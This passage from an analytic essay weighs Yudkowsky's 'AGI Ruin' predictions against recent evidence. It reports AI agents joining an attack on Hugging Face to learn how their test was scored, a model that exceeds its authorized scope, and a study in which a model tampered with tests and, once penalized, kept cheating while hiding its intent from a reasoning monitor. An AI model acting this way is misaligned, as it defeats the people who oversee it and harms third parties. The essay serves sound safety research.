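The Hugging Face attack was a less artificial case. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the agents' behavior and reasoning afterwards. Its "Brief independent investigation" (August 2026) found that they seemed to have acted mainly to learn how their test was scored. METR could therefore say something about the motive, but only after about 700 agents had joined the attack.

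The first claim is *undecided*. People can sometimes find a goal that somebody has hidden, and sometimes reconstruct a motive from a machine's written reasoning. But nobody has shown that these methods would expose a capable system that was trying to conceal its plans.

A clearer test of Yudkowsky's second claim is coming. OpenAI knows that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority and has a strong commercial reason to fix this. If it can produce an equally capable model that stays within bounds, even in situations the fix did not cover, then knowing about the fault will have helped OpenAI remove it. If the next model still exceeds its authority, but less obviously, point 26 of "AGI Ruin" will look much better supported.

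### Does punishing bad thoughts hide them?

In point 27, Yudkowsky predicted that training an AI against a detector of hostile thoughts would partly reduce such thoughts and partly make them harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran nearly this experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025).

The researchers used a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When they rewarded it for getting programs to pass automated tests, it sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to. A second, weaker model could read this reasoning and catch the cheating. They then penalized the first model whenever the second one flagged its reasoning. A little of this training made the model behave better. With too much of it, the model went on cheating at a significant rate but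 stopped mentioning its intentions.

This is clear evidence for both halves of Yudkowsky's claim. However, the experiment dealt with written reasoning. The same principle may well apply when developers train against a detector that reads the network's internal activity, but the experiment doesn't prove that.

The result is much weaker evidence for doom. Most optimists could have predicted it too, since people who are punished for admitting things tend to stop admitting them. If an optimist would have given it an 80 percent chance and a pessimist 95 percent, it should raise a 50 percent belief in doom only to about 54 percent. Christiano could even cite it as support for his argument that people would learn things like this from weaker systems. Researchers found a dangerous effect in a system too weak to hurt anyone, and other developers can now avoid training too hard against the reasoning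 they want to monitor.

Reasoning may also become hard to read even if no one penalizes it. OpenAI's olympiad model wrote its proofs in strange, broken English, full of reassurances to itself. OpenAI had been training it to solve hard problems, which apparently didn't require clear prose. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* warned that such writing should worry anyone who hopes to keep monitoring how these systems think.

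### Has the field made progress?

In point 38, Yudkowsky claimed that the field was making no real progress on its *lethal* problems and couldn't recognize any. This is the hardest of these claims to check, because he allowed for progress on other problems, which wouldn't count against it.

AI systems have become easier to direct. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models grew much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anybody discovering a general solution to alignment. The company released each model, saw what went wrong and patched it. Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because patching works on faults that people notice and survive, and the problems he calls lethal are ones they would either not notice or not survive. GPT-6.1 Astra's trouble with its authorized scope also suggests that obedience does not improve steadily as models become more capable, though one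 model is weak evidence of a trend.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the field has made real progress, and it won't as long as the two sides mean different things by "progress." The claim that the field can't recognize progress is weaker. Marks and colleagues knew what they had hidden, so they could tell which teams had found it without Yudkowsky's supervision.

Researchers could turn this into a fairer test of the pessimism. One group would hide goals in increasingly capable models and train some of the models to resist discovery, and other groups would look for the goals. If Yudkowsky is right, the searchers should do worse as the models improve, and should eventually fail all at once. If Christiano is right, better tools and help from earlier models should let them keep up. Yudkowsky could object that planted goals only weakly resemble real ones, as he did about training an AI to refuse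 a toy version of a takeover. But he could still say beforehand how many of the planted goals he expects the searchers to find.
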